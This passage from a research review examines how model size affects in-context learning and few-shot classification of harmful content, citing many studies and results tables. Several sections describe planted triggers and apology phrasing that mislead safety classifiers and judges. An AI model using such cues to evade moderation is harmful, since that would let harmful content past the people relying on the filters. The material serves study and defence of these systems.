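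Some jumps also remain with continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes on several such measures at once. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), scores from training runs with different random starting points can fall into two groups, even though the average across many runs changes gradually. If so, a jump between two sizes may partly reflect chance in training, and most studies in this field tested only one model of each size.

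*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that pooling easy and hard items can also create an apparent threshold that neither group shows separately. This objection could apply to the results of Wei and colleagues and of Pan and colleagues, who average over many datasets.

### Recognition and learning during training

The Pythia models are useful for isolating size because they share a training set-up. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested six of them, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, along with five models from other developers. At 17 points in each model's training, they used Pan and colleagues' method of measuring task recognition with random labels and task learning with abstract ones. The tests covered 16 datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt.

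Wang and colleagues say the two abilities compete when one score rises and the other falls between two of these points, both by more than one percentage point. They measure the intensity of the competition as

intensity = size of the fall / size of the rise

If accuracy with abstract labels rises by four points while accuracy with random labels falls by two, the intensity is 0.5. If both accuracies move in the same direction, the intensity is zero.

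Wang and colleagues found some competition in every model they examined, and in some models it occurred more than half the time. Models whose average competition was more intense tended to be worse at in-context learning by the end of training (a correlation of −0.591). Among the Pythia models, the average intensity fell sharply with size, except in the 1-billion-parameter model. They suggest that a larger network has room to handle the two abilities separately.

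"Competition" may be too strong for these results. Two scores that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time, so the frequency of opposite movements doesn't show that one ability suppresses the other. The correlation also pools models of different sizes, and larger models could have less competition and better in-context learning without the first causing the second.

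Training data seemed to matter as well. MiniCPM-2B's in-context learning had stopped improving steadily, but it rose again when its developers added high-quality labelled data late in training. The similar-sized Pythia model had no such change in its data, and its in-context learning kept fluctuating. Wang and colleagues also combined the predictions of two versions of a model saved at different points in training, one best at recognition and the other best at learning. With this method, two small models did better than a single model with more than twice their combined parameters.

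### Patterns made of random tokens

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) used the Pythia models to test whether in-context learning is memorisation or something closer to a symbolic algorithm, which applies the same steps whatever the tokens are. They built prompts from randomly chosen tokens, in sequences very unlikely to appear in the training text, so a model that only repeated memorised text would fail.

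One of their tasks closely resembles the moderator's word rule. Each demonstration is a short string of tokens followed by a label, and the model has to learn from these examples that the label depends on which of two target tokens the string contains. In the harder version, ten irrelevant tokens surround the target. The table gives accuracy in per cent, from 1,000 examples per task.

| Task | 70M | 160M | 410M | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
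|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy what followed a ten-token sequence | 4.8 | 51.8 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| The same, with ten random tokens inserted in the sequence | 0.2 | 8.7 | 45.2 | 76.1 | 58.9 | 70.7 |
| Pick out the second of four tokens | 0.0 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 18.4 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Label by target token, no irrelevant tokens | 25.5 | 55.2 | 97.5 | 96.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Label by target token, ten irrelevant tokens | 18.6 | 37.1 | 65.7 | 60.5 | 68.3 | 66.9 |

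Size made a very large difference up to 410 million parameters, but very little difference on the labelling tasks after that. The smallest models could not reliably match even a single token, so only small models above a certain size can be described as surface matchers. Once a model could find the relevant token, making it about 30 times larger hardly helped it ignore the irrelevant ones.

Size did not determine performance across model families either. Llama 3.2 1B scored 88.7% on copying with inserted tokens, while the largest Pythia model, which has roughly ten times as many parameters, scored 70.7%. Something in Llama's training or design more than made up for its smaller size.

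To test whether in-context learning is a symbolic algorithm, Niu and colleagues repeated the copying task with rarer tokens. They estimated rarity from a token's position in the model's vocabulary, where common tokens tend to come first. An algorithm that worked on any token should have been unaffected, but accuracy fell as the tokens became rarer. The gap between common and rare tokens was about the same in all models with at least 410 million parameters, and it stopped shrinking after about 20,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither pure memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm, and that larger models would probably not close the gap. However, rare tokens might have poorly trained internal representations, which could cause even a general copying procedure to fail.

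Accuracy at translating single words, by contrast, rose gradually with model size and kept improving late in training. But translation depends on vocabulary learned in training, so this gain may come from that knowledge as much as from better use of the examples.

### When more examples close the gap

A model that fails with a few demonstrations may succeed with many. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine formal tasks with up to 100 demonstrations. The models had to decide, for example, whether a string of digits contained an even number of zeros or whether one string was the reverse of another. The inputs used artificial symbols to limit how much training could help the models. De Wynter also mislabelled 5% of the items, so a model that learned a rule perfectly would score about 95%.

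Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 demonstrations, far more than in most of the experiments described so far. The gap between models narrowed with more demonstrations but remained on some tasks. All four models reached 95% or 96% at finding a fixed pattern in a string, but on reversed strings GPT-4o's best score was 77% and Phi-3.5's was 54%.

Some of the narrowing may have little to do with learning rules. De Wynter marked answers in the wrong format as incorrect, and prompts with only two demonstrations and no instructions often produced such answers. On prompts without instructions, averaged over all numbers of demonstrations, GPT-4 Turbo scored 28% and Mixtral 50%. Extra examples may have taught GPT-4 Turbo, the stronger model, more about the answer format than about the rule.

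Accuracy also fell when the test items came from a different distribution than the demonstrations, and GPT-4o's fell the most. De Wynter concludes that models rely on statistical regularities in the prompt and do not fully identify the relations behind them. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, since OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes of its two models and the four models differ in training and design.

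*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* provides a formula for how the number of examples affects a model's answers. In the earlier Bayesian example, every flipped demonstration multiplied the odds in favour of the reversed task by the same amount. In this account, each new demonstration adds less than the one before. If p is the probability of following the demonstrations and N is their number, then

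log [ p / (1 − p) ] = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the model's starting preference, which is negative if it favours the ordinary answer. The number γ measures how strongly the model responds to evidence, and α measures how quickly the value of extra examples declines. The model is equally likely to give either answer when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

The table compares two hypothetical models with the same starting preference (b = −4) and the same decline (α = 0.5), but one responds twice as strongly to the examples.

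| Demonstrations | Probability of following them, γ = 1 | Probability of following them, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% |
| 8 | 24% | 84% |
| 16 | 50% | 98% |
| 64 | 98% | Nearly 100% |

In a test with eight demonstrations, only the second model would seem able to flip its labels, but with 64 the two would look almost the same. Krishna Kumar's experiments stopped at eight, so they may have measured how quickly small models respond to demonstrations rather than whether those models can follow the flip.

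In the experiments, Llama 3.1 70B took on a persona after a few examples, while models of 7 to 9 billion parameters often needed more. This is consistent with a larger γ or a weaker starting preference, but the researchers did not compare the larger and smaller models on flipped labels. They also fitted these values to each model's behaviour, so the formula doesn't predict them from model size.

The researchers also changed the model's starting preference directly by adding a vector to its internal activity (activation steering). They fitted the formula at some steering strengths and tested it at others. For Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted and actual switching points on the persona tasks correlated at 0.97. This is good evidence that examples and steering combine as the formula describes, but the researchers had already used the same model and tasks to fit the formula. The formula also implies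 that enough examples will always override the starting preference, whereas Kossen and colleagues saw models' certainty level off.

### Flipped labels at about one billion parameters

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* tested seven models with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and all seven did better at giving flipped labels with demonstrations than without. This suggests that following flipped labels does not require a large model. Three of the models are transformers, two are state space models, and two are hybrids. State space models read text in order and keep a running summary of it, whereas transformers look back at earlier tokens. The models with attention layers improved most as the number of demonstrations grew.

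The tasks differ from the usual film-review tests. Of the 16 datasets, five concern hate speech, six ask how two texts are related, two ask about a writer's stance, one checks claims about the climate, and only two concern sentiment. A small model often has a strong and accurate preference about whether a review is favourable. It is likely to be much less sure whether one sentence follows from another, so the demonstrations would have a weaker preference to override, and b in the formula above would be closer to zero.

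The results may also overstate how well the models learned the flip, because the published comparison shows gains over prompts without demonstrations. A model that is right 60% of the time on a two-label task would score 40% against flipped labels. If the demonstrations only made it answer at random, its score would rise to 50%. Two of the models, Zamba2 1.2B and Mamba2 1.3B, gained almost nothing from correctly labelled demonstrations but did gain from flipped ones, as one would expect if the demonstrations had this effect. The study therefore shows that flipped examples can influence very small models, but it is weaker evidence that the models reliably learned the new pairing. It also included no larger models for comparison, so it can't show whether size would have helped.

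### Comparisons that vary only size

The best evidence about size comes from model families trained on the same text, such as the eight GPT-3 models, the PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and Pythia. In each family, larger models made better use of demonstrations on at least some tasks, so size seems to improve some kinds of learning from examples. But even these comparisons can't separate the effect of more parameters from the effect of more computation, because a larger model needs more computation to process the same text.

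The experiments that test abstraction most directly are less well controlled. Chan and colleagues tested only three language models, each a different size. Minegishi and colleagues compared sizes within the Gemma, Qwen and InternVL families, but developers don't always train every size in a family the same way.

Other comparisons, such as those among the InstructGPT and Codex models, between Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, and among de Wynter's four models, only compare stronger models with weaker ones. Differences in training or reasoning can also outweigh size. Qwen3.5 9B outscored the older Qwen3 32B on grid puzzles, and written reasoning more than doubled Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of relational choices. With extra tuning, an 8-billion-parameter model did better on arbitrary labels than a 62-billion-parameter model without it.

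Two experiments using ordinary text come closest to varying only model size while testing a misleading feature against the intended rule. Tang and colleagues found that OPT models got no better overall at resisting a planted trigger between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters, but PaLM got much better at the betting questions in Hindsight Neglect between 8 and 540 billion. Greater size probably helped PaLM ignore the outcome of the bet, though this result covers only one task and one family of models.

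## Few-shot classification of harmful content across model sizes

In *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification*, Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2025) compared how well four Llama 3 models, with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, classify harmful content. With nine examples in the prompt, the largest model was the most accurate, but the smallest did about as well as the one with 8 billion parameters.

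### Safe, borderline and unsafe texts

Pinzuti and colleagues began with 15,869 posts from five public collections about stress, depression and other mental-health problems. From each post, GPT-3.5 wrote three short descriptions of a scene. The safe version was hopeful, the borderline version expressed distress without explicit harm, and the unsafe version showed one of six kinds of harm, such as violence, drug use or self-harm. The models sorted these texts into the three classes, and few-shot prompts gave three examples of each. The table shows accuracy in per cent, where random guessing would give 33.

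| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 49.5 | 80.3 | 30.8 |
| 3B | 50.9 | 78.0 | 27.1 |
| 8B | 48.7 | 80.6 | 31.9 |
| 70B | 66.1 | 87.4 | 21.3 |

With nine examples, the smallest model scored 80.3%, while the largest, which is seventy times its size, scored 66.1% without any. The examples also cut the gap between these two models from 16.6 points to 7.1. However, the larger model had less room to improve, and the examples removed about 60% of each model's errors. The few-shot scores of the three smaller models differ by less than three points, which is not much more than the variation between runs. The models differ mainly in size, but they also come from three releases of Llama 3.

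A model could also sort many of the texts by style, without judging whether they described anything harmful, because the instructions to GPT-3.5 allowed metaphor in the borderline texts, ruled it out in the unsafe ones and asked for a positive tone in the safe ones. Pinzuti and colleagues acknowledge that such quirks may have raised the scores. The examples and the test texts also came from the same generator and the same three classes, so the test measures how well models label more of the same kind of harm.

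### Results by kind of harm

In another test, the models had to say which of six kinds of harm an unsafe text showed. The prompt listed all six and gave one example of each. The next table shows few-shot accuracy in per cent. The first three rows average five runs with 100 texts per category, and the last three come from a single run with about 30. The last column shows the smallest model after the researchers fine-tuned it on texts from the same dataset.

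| Kind of harm | 1B | 3B | 8B | 70B | 1B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 100.0 | 92.4 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 81 |
| Violence and hate | 0.0 | 90.3 | 63.5 | 85.7 | 99 |
| Regulated substances | 0.0 | 11.5 | 68.9 | 70.5 | 78 |
| Criminal planning | 0.0 | 48.3 | 95.0 | 94.7 | – |
| Sexual content | 10.0 | 51.9 | 78.9 | 72.2 | – |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 13.3 | 17.9 | 19.2 | 40.0 | – |

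Average accuracy on the first three categories rose with model size, from 33.3% to 64.7%, 75.7% and 83.9%. Results within individual categories were less regular. On violence and hate, the 3-billion-parameter model beat both larger ones. On regulated substances, accuracy jumped between 3 and 8 billion parameters and then hardly changed.

The smallest model's perfect score on suicide and self-harm is misleading. It got every text in that category right and every text in the next two categories wrong, as it would if it gave the same answer every time. This model nearly matched the 8-billion-parameter one at separating safe, borderline and unsafe texts, so a good score on broad safety labels is weak evidence that a model can make finer distinctions.

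The low scores for guns may partly reflect an unclear boundary between categories. Two of the six examples in the prompt involve a gun, and the researchers labelled one as a weapons case and the other as self-harm. All the examples in the prompt and all the texts used for these figures were unsafe, so the figures do not measure how often the models would label safe text as unsafe.

Fine-tuning raised the smallest model's average on the first three categories to 86%, slightly above the 83.9% that the 70-billion-parameter model reached from examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned model needed less than 2 gigabytes of graphics memory, under a twentieth of what the largest model used. But it was worse on suicide and self-harm, the category that may matter most in a mental-health service. DistilBERT, a small language model of an older type, averaged about 84% after similar training. These results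 compare a few examples in a prompt with training on a large set of texts by the same generator, and they do not show that the small models would work on a new kind of harm.

### Hate speech

Two studies described earlier also tested hate speech classification, using the ETHOS dataset. Mollas, Chrysopoulou and Karlos (*ETHOS*, 2020) collected the comments from YouTube and Reddit and had crowd workers check the labels. According to *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2024), 44.39% of the 998 comments in ETHOS are hate speech, so a model that always answered "not hate" would be right about 56% of the time.

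Wei and colleagues used the labels "foo" and "bar", with eight examples of each. The two smaller Codex models scored around chance, while the largest scored above 80%. Accuracy also rose sharply between the 8- and 62-billion-parameter PaLM models, which allow a better-controlled comparison of sizes. Each score is based on only 100 comments, but a rise from chance to 80% is too large to be sampling error.

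Krishna Kumar made the task easier by telling the models to look for hate speech and using the labels "HATE" and "NOT_HATE". The table shows accuracy in per cent against the true labels.

| Model | No examples | 1 correct | 1 flipped | 8 correct | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2 | 42.5 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.0 | 48.0 | 53.8 | 68.4 | 59.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.9 | 60.6 | 62.1 | 69.1 | 57.3 |
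| Mistral 7B | 67.8 | 64.7 | 63.7 | 72.4 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.3 | 53.2 | 48.0 | 78.1 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 40.5 | 45.5 | 63.6 | 75.2 | 34.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 66.4 | 54.4 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 53.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 62.8 | 67.5 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 43.1 |

Eight correct examples raised accuracy by between about 5 and 43 points in every model except the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which improved only from 66.4% to 66.8%. With eight examples, accuracy did not consistently rise with model size. Gemma 3 1B was more accurate than Gemma 3 4B and the tuned Llama, and only two points less accurate than Gemma 3 12B.

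The models that gained the most had started below 45%, worse than always answering "not hate". Some of their improvement had little to do with learning what counts as hate speech. One example with the wrong label raised Gemma 3 1B from 30.2% to 71.0%, far more than one with the right label did. The mislabelled example probably changed how readily the model gave each answer.

The labels did matter once the prompt had eight examples. When those labels were flipped, four of the eight models gave the flipped answer more often than the true one, and Gemma 3 1B gave the flipped answer about 64% of the time. This fits Yoo and colleagues' finding that hate speech classification was unusually sensitive to wrong labels.

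The two studies are consistent. When the labels are "foo" and "bar", a model has to infer from the examples that hate speech is the relevant distinction, and larger models did this better. When the prompt names the task, a small model can use what it learned in training. Both studies drew their examples and test comments from the same collection, so the test comments contained the same kind of harm as the examples. Neither study tested, for instance, whether examples of racist comments help a model recognise attacks on a religion.

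### Kinds of harm missing from the examples

Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, came closer to testing an unseen kind of harm. They wanted to let users set their own filters by editing a prompt. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B on toxic comments, spam text messages and negative film reviews, all of which they treated as "harmful". The models are too close in size to show whether a larger one would do better.

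Zhang and colleagues chose the examples either at random, with equal numbers for each label, or by their similarity to the query in wording or meaning. They scored most results by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful texts that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When one prompt had to cover all three kinds of harm, similar examples worked better in short prompts and random ones in long prompts. Llama's best F1 was 91.8% with 192 random examples, against 86.3% with similar ones. The model seems to have drawn on a wider range of the examples, because similar ones should have kept their advantage if it had only been copying the label of the closest match.

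To simulate a new category, the researchers removed all toxic comments from the examples, leaving only spam and negative reviews as harmful. With enough of these examples, Llama still blocked more than 98% of toxic comments. When the prompt was short, adding one or two toxic comments raised the block rate sharply, and a written definition of toxicity also helped. With 16 or more other examples, the definition made little difference. Performance on spam and reviews stayed about the same throughout.

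The prompt had no examples of toxicity, but Llama's training data almost certainly included the idea that abusive comments are harmful, and the label was the word "harmful". Task recognition therefore explains the result at least as well as a rule inferred from spam and film reviews does. A high blocking rate also doesn't account for false alarms, which were more common when one prompt covered all three kinds of harm than when each had its own.

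Removing a category is a better test of learning, because the examples contradict the model's prior. Zhang and colleagues relabelled a few toxic comments as "benign", as a user who did not mind them might. One or two were enough when the prompt contained few other examples, but their effect weakened as more examples of spam and negative reviews were added. Four or more worked reliably. With eight relabelled comments, a new definition and 128 other examples, Llama let through about 99% of toxic comments. Its F1 on spam and reviews held steady or rose slightly, so it had not stopped flagging content in general. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore learn an exception that contradicts its prior, at least for a category it already recognises.

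In a third experiment, the user wanted to block rewordings of one particular text. The researchers automatically altered harmful texts and put the original and up to four altered copies in the prompt. For toxic comments and negative reviews, one altered copy raised the blocking rate above 99%, but for heavily altered spam, four copies lowered it below 90%. This is the clearest case where a model could succeed by matching surface features, because the query shared most of its words with an example.

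### Posts from Mastodon

Results on tidy datasets can also overstate how well a model would do on a real platform. Zhang and colleagues collected posts from the social network Mastodon and labelled 3,000 of them by hand, 1,202 as harmful. The table shows Llama's results with 48 random examples, in per cent.

| Examples in the prompt | Precision | Recall | Harmless posts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
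| From the public datasets | 72.4 | 88.3 | 20.3 | 79.5 |
| From Mastodon | 71.4 | 83.6 | 22.4 | 77.0 |
| From Mastodon, with reasons | 96.6 | 80.0 | 1.9 | 87.5 |

The same number of examples had given an F1 of 88.7% on the public datasets. Replacing those examples with ones from Mastodon made the results slightly worse, although it should have helped if the problem was unfamiliar language. The researchers suspect that the labels of real posts are too ambiguous to learn from on their own. A post can be both friendly and full of swearing, and about a third of the 3,000 posts fitted more than one category.

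Adding a reason for each label helped much more. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, wrote the reasons after seeing the correct labels. Llama then flagged 34 harmless posts, down from about 365 with the public examples, but missed 240 harmful ones, up from about 141. Whether that is an improvement depends on which mistake is worse. The new prompt also made Llama write its own reason before each label, so some of the gain may come from chain of thought rather than the examples.

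The way the researchers picked the posts makes recall look higher than it would be in use. Half came from the 16% of posts that Llama had flagged in a first pass, and half from the 84% it had not. If Llama's answers in the test largely matched that first pass, restoring the original proportions would lower recall with the public examples from 88% to about 60%, and the share of harmless posts flagged from 20% to about 5%.

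The Mastodon posts test new language and a new setting more than new kinds of harm, because the categories were still toxicity, spam and negative sentiment. Identifying the category was harder than flagging harm in general. When Llama had to choose a single category, its F1 on toxic posts was only 56.3%, even with reasons in the prompt.

### Classifiers trained for moderation

Developers can also train a model to moderate content without examples in the prompt. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared such classifiers on requests to chatbots about finance, medicine and law, where technical language can disguise harmful intent. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset, and someone who asks how to hide large haircuts may be trying to mislead investors.

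Size did not reliably predict performance among these classifiers. ShieldGemma, with 9 billion parameters, had an F1 of 17.3%. Four others with 7 billion ranged from 59.3% to 84.4%, and ExpGuard, also with 7 billion, reached 93.3%. On chatbots' responses, a 13-billion-parameter classifier scored 64.5% and a 7-billion-parameter one from the same developers scored 68.5%. These figures show how much training matters, but they do not isolate the effect of size because the range of sizes is narrow and the models differ in training and design.

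ExpGuard's main result covers the same kind of harm it was trained on, because its training and test requests came from the same process. GPT-4o wrote the harmful ones around technical terms from Wikipedia. When Choi and colleagues removed the specialised material from training, F1 on requests fell to 85.3%, still slightly above the best competing classifier, and F1 on responses fell only from 92.7% to 92.0%. This version had only general training, so its scores on specialised fields are some evidence of generalisation to unfamiliar forms of harm.

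Another kind of classifier takes a written policy in place of examples. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions such as "Does this content promote violence?" about a text or image. The model scores content by the probability of "yes" relative to "no" and flags it if the score is above one half. Much of the training used contrasting pairs. For example, the same text about arson might appear with a question about violence, answered "yes", and with a question about a related harm that the text does not involve, answered "no". The model therefore had to use the question, not just detect harmful content.

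Shieldstral and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a larger model with 20 billion parameters that reasons before it answers, both averaged an F1 of 84.9% on a range of public text benchmarks. On policies worded and divided differently from those in training, GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3%. The models also differ in training and in their use of reasoning, so size may not explain the gap.

Calvi and colleagues designed this second test to measure how well the model adapts to new policies. None of its narrow categories exactly matched a training category, but ten of its twelve broad areas had a loose counterpart in training. The test therefore mostly covers new boundaries between familiar harms. For example, one policy separates sexual assault from harassment, while the training data had a single category for sex crimes.

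Results on a separate validation set suggest that adapting to such boundaries required specialised training. Before safety training, the 3-billion-parameter model answered "no" every time. Training on public safety data raised its F1 to 61.1%, still below the 77% or so it would have got by always answering "yes". Adding the artificially generated pairs raised it to 84.4%, and combining several versions of the model raised it to 88.7%.

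## Whether the evidence justifies trusting larger models with safety labels

A company that moderates messages might reason that larger models are better at abstracting patterns, so a large model with a few labelled examples in its prompt will recognise kinds of harm that the examples leave out. That argument needs four premises:

1. Larger models find the intended rule behind a set of examples more often than smaller ones do.
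2. "Harmful" is a rule of the kind they find.
3. A few examples are enough to show which rule the company means.
4. The messages the model meets in use resemble the examples.

The last premise must mean that new messages break the same policy for the same reason as the old ones, however different they look. If they looked like the old ones, they wouldn't be a new kind of harm.

### Finding the intended rule

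Tests with shapes, patterns and grid puzzles reasonably support the first premise, since larger models usually did better than smaller ones in the same family. The support is weaker for ordinary text, where a model may get a good few-shot score without inferring a rule.

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models sort political texts into categories and gave them the labelled examples most similar to each text. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, the examples raised Mistral 7B's F1 from 54.8% to 77.4%. Taking the most common label among the same examples, without using Mistral, gave 93% of that gain. Llama 3.3 70B reached 80.6%, about three points more than Mistral. Most of the improvement was therefore available to a method that uses no information about what the categories mean, though this doesn't prove that the models were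 just counting labels. Counting labels would help little with a new kind of harm that has no similar example.

### Whether "harmful" is that kind of rule

Anyone who knows the colour rule can label a blue triangle by looking at it, but whether a post is harmful can depend on who wrote it and what a platform's policy forbids.

Reclaimed slurs are a clear case, because members of a group may use affectionately a word that outsiders use as an insult. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. They were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a post often doesn't reveal. The systems' agreement with the majority label, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. WildGuard, a moderation model,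 flagged every reclaimed use, although it was built to check chatbot requests rather than posts. Written definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use helped some systems and made others worse.

People also disagree when they work from the same written rules. In an example from *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), independent coders using a codebook for spotting politicians who claim credit reached an agreement of only about 0.43 on a similar scale. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of moderation models, reports that public benchmarks apply inconsistent harm policies and introduces a "Controversial" label for inputs that reasonable policies could classify differently. If five raters split three to two on a post, even a model that always predicts the majority will agree with only three of them.

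A company can settle some of these disagreements by writing its own policy, but models don't always follow a policy that departs from a word's usual meaning. HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test posts, counts abuse as hate speech only if it targets a protected group, so "You are human garbage" doesn't qualify. Wang and Song (2026) tested four recent models on it without giving them examples, in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. All four were wrong on the same 26 posts, about ten times as many as expected by chance. Of these posts, 24 involved abuse of individuals or of groups the policy doesn't protect, so the models evidently applied a broader definition of hate speech than the benchmark's.

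Wang and Song also compared sentences that were identical except for the group they attacked. One model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about six other groups. When it missed them, it tended to describe the sentences as personal dislike. Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt reduced the gap only to 6.7 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The definition doesn't list immigration status, and after it was added, Hy4 missed 13 hateful posts about immigrants that it had caught before.

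A larger model may be more likely to keep using a category name's usual meaning when given a new definition. In another experiment, Mishra and colleagues paired each category's name with a different category's definition and gave the models no examples. The table shows the percentage of 200 texts per dataset for which two Llama models followed the new definitions or kept the original meanings. The remaining answers matched neither.

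| Texts | 8B, new definition | 8B, original meaning | 70B, new definition | 70B, original meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 28.0 | 45.5 | 24.5 | 57.0 |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 18.0 | 32.5 | 24.5 | 45.0 |
| Party manifestos | 7.0 | 31.5 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

The larger model kept the original meaning more often on all three datasets, though the two models come from different Llama releases and the researchers tried only one rearrangement. When the researchers changed the definitions of political violence but not the labels on the examples, the 70-billion-parameter model's F1 under the new scheme was 39.2%. Relabelling the examples to match the new definitions raised it to 79.3%. A few-shot prompt can therefore convey an unusual policy, at least for categories that the examples cover.

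### Whether a few examples pin the rule down

The moderator's original prompt had two posts to remove, both threats to kill someone, and two harmless posts to keep. At least three policies fit all four labels, but they differ in how they treat other kinds of harm.

| New post | Remove threats of violence | Remove all threats | Remove anything meant to frighten or hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay me or your boss sees the photos." | keep | remove | remove |
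| "Nobody here would miss you if you left." | keep | keep | remove |

A model that abstracted "threats of violence" perfectly would keep both posts. The examples don't show whether the moderator wanted that, so it is unclear whether keeping them would be a mistake.

More examples of the same kinds of harm wouldn't settle how a policy treats other kinds. If a policy either removes or keeps each of ten kinds of harm, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible policies. Examples that cover four of the kinds leave 2⁶ = 64 policies, and a hundred more examples of those four still leave 64. A preference for simple rules would favour some of these policies over others, but real policies are often lists with exceptions. To label a kind of harm that the examples leave out, the model has to rely on some prior idea of which kinds belong together.

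That prior may not favour harm as the basis for a label. When Si and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned GPT-3 comments in which toxicity and the religion mentioned both predicted the label, it labelled by toxicity 42.0% of the time and by religion 58.0%. Label words that pointed to toxicity raised its use of toxicity only to 49.5%, while label words that pointed to religion raised its use of religion to 92.3%. If most of a moderator's harmful examples mentioned one religion, such a model might flag comments for mentioning that religion.

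### Surface cues in offensive-language labels

Tests with planted cues show what can happen when new messages differ from the examples. Tang and colleagues repeated their misleading-trigger experiment on OLID, a collection of social media posts labelled offensive or not offensive. The table shows percentage accuracy, with the drop in percentage points in brackets.

| Model | Ordinary prompts and posts | Word trigger | Sentence trigger |
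|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 73.2 | 67.7 (5.4) | 43.9 (29.2) |
| OPT-2.7B | 75.1 | 71.7 (3.5) | 54.9 (20.2) |
| OPT-6.7B | 77.1 | 65.9 (11.2) | 52.0 (25.1) |
| OPT-13B | 80.1 | 65.0 (15.2) | 48.0 (32.2) |

The largest model was the most accurate on ordinary posts but lost the most accuracy with both triggers. With the word trigger, it became the least accurate of the four. The trend was less regular with the sentence trigger, as the smallest model lost nearly as much as the largest and ended up the least accurate. All four models are old and small by current standards. On the betting questions described earlier, a model with 540 billion parameters overcame a cue that misled a smaller one, but nobody has shown the same recovery for offensive language.

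Real examples may well share a style, even if they are unlikely to end with "This is a shortcut". Tang and colleagues found that Shakespearean or biblical phrasing also worked as a trigger in film reviews. A moderator who takes all the harmful examples from one forum could similarly lead the model to treat that forum's slang as a sign of harm.

### Surface cues in safety judgements

Models can also learn such cues in training. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 models which of two chatbot answers was safer, without giving examples. They then added an apology to the start of one answer and left the rest, including any harmful content, unchanged. In one test the two answers were otherwise identical, so a good judge would call a tie. In a more realistic test, the answers came from different chatbots, and they measured how much the apology changed each chatbot's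 overall win rate. They also swapped the order of the answers.

The table shows a larger and a smaller model from each of five families. Each figure is the absolute size of the effect in percentage points, so a perfect judge would score 0.

| Family | Apology, identical answers: larger / smaller | Apology, different answers: larger / smaller | Order, different answers: larger / smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
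| Llama 3 | 66 / 48 | 6 / 12 | 18 / 4 |
| Command R | 2 / 49 | 1 / 8 | 13 / 0 |
| Mistral | 39 / 40 | 1 / 5 | 12 / 1 |
| Claude 3 | 46 / 67 | 4 / 10 | 16 / 29 |
| GPT-4o | 83 / 76 | 13 / 12 | 15 / 23 |

When the answers being compared differed, the larger model was less affected by the apology in four of the five families, but less affected by the order of the answers in only two. Larger models generally agreed more with human raters, but that agreement didn't guarantee resistance to irrelevant phrasing. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that a judge can agree with the raters by looking for apologies if most of the safe answers in a test set begin with one.

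### Harmless text that sounds alarming

A model that relies on alarming words will flag harmless posts, such as the post about the heat that appears in the moderator's prompt. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) measured how often models flagged harmless items and missed harmful ones, using about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, half of them harmful. One benchmark, XSTest, contains harmless requests written to sound unsafe.

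Qwen2.5's 7-billion-parameter model missed 26.1% of the harmful items and flagged 15.1% of the harmless ones. The 32-billion-parameter version missed only 8.7% of the harmful items but flagged 18.6% of the harmless ones. Hu treats the larger model's result as only indicative because it comes from a single run at mixed numerical precision.

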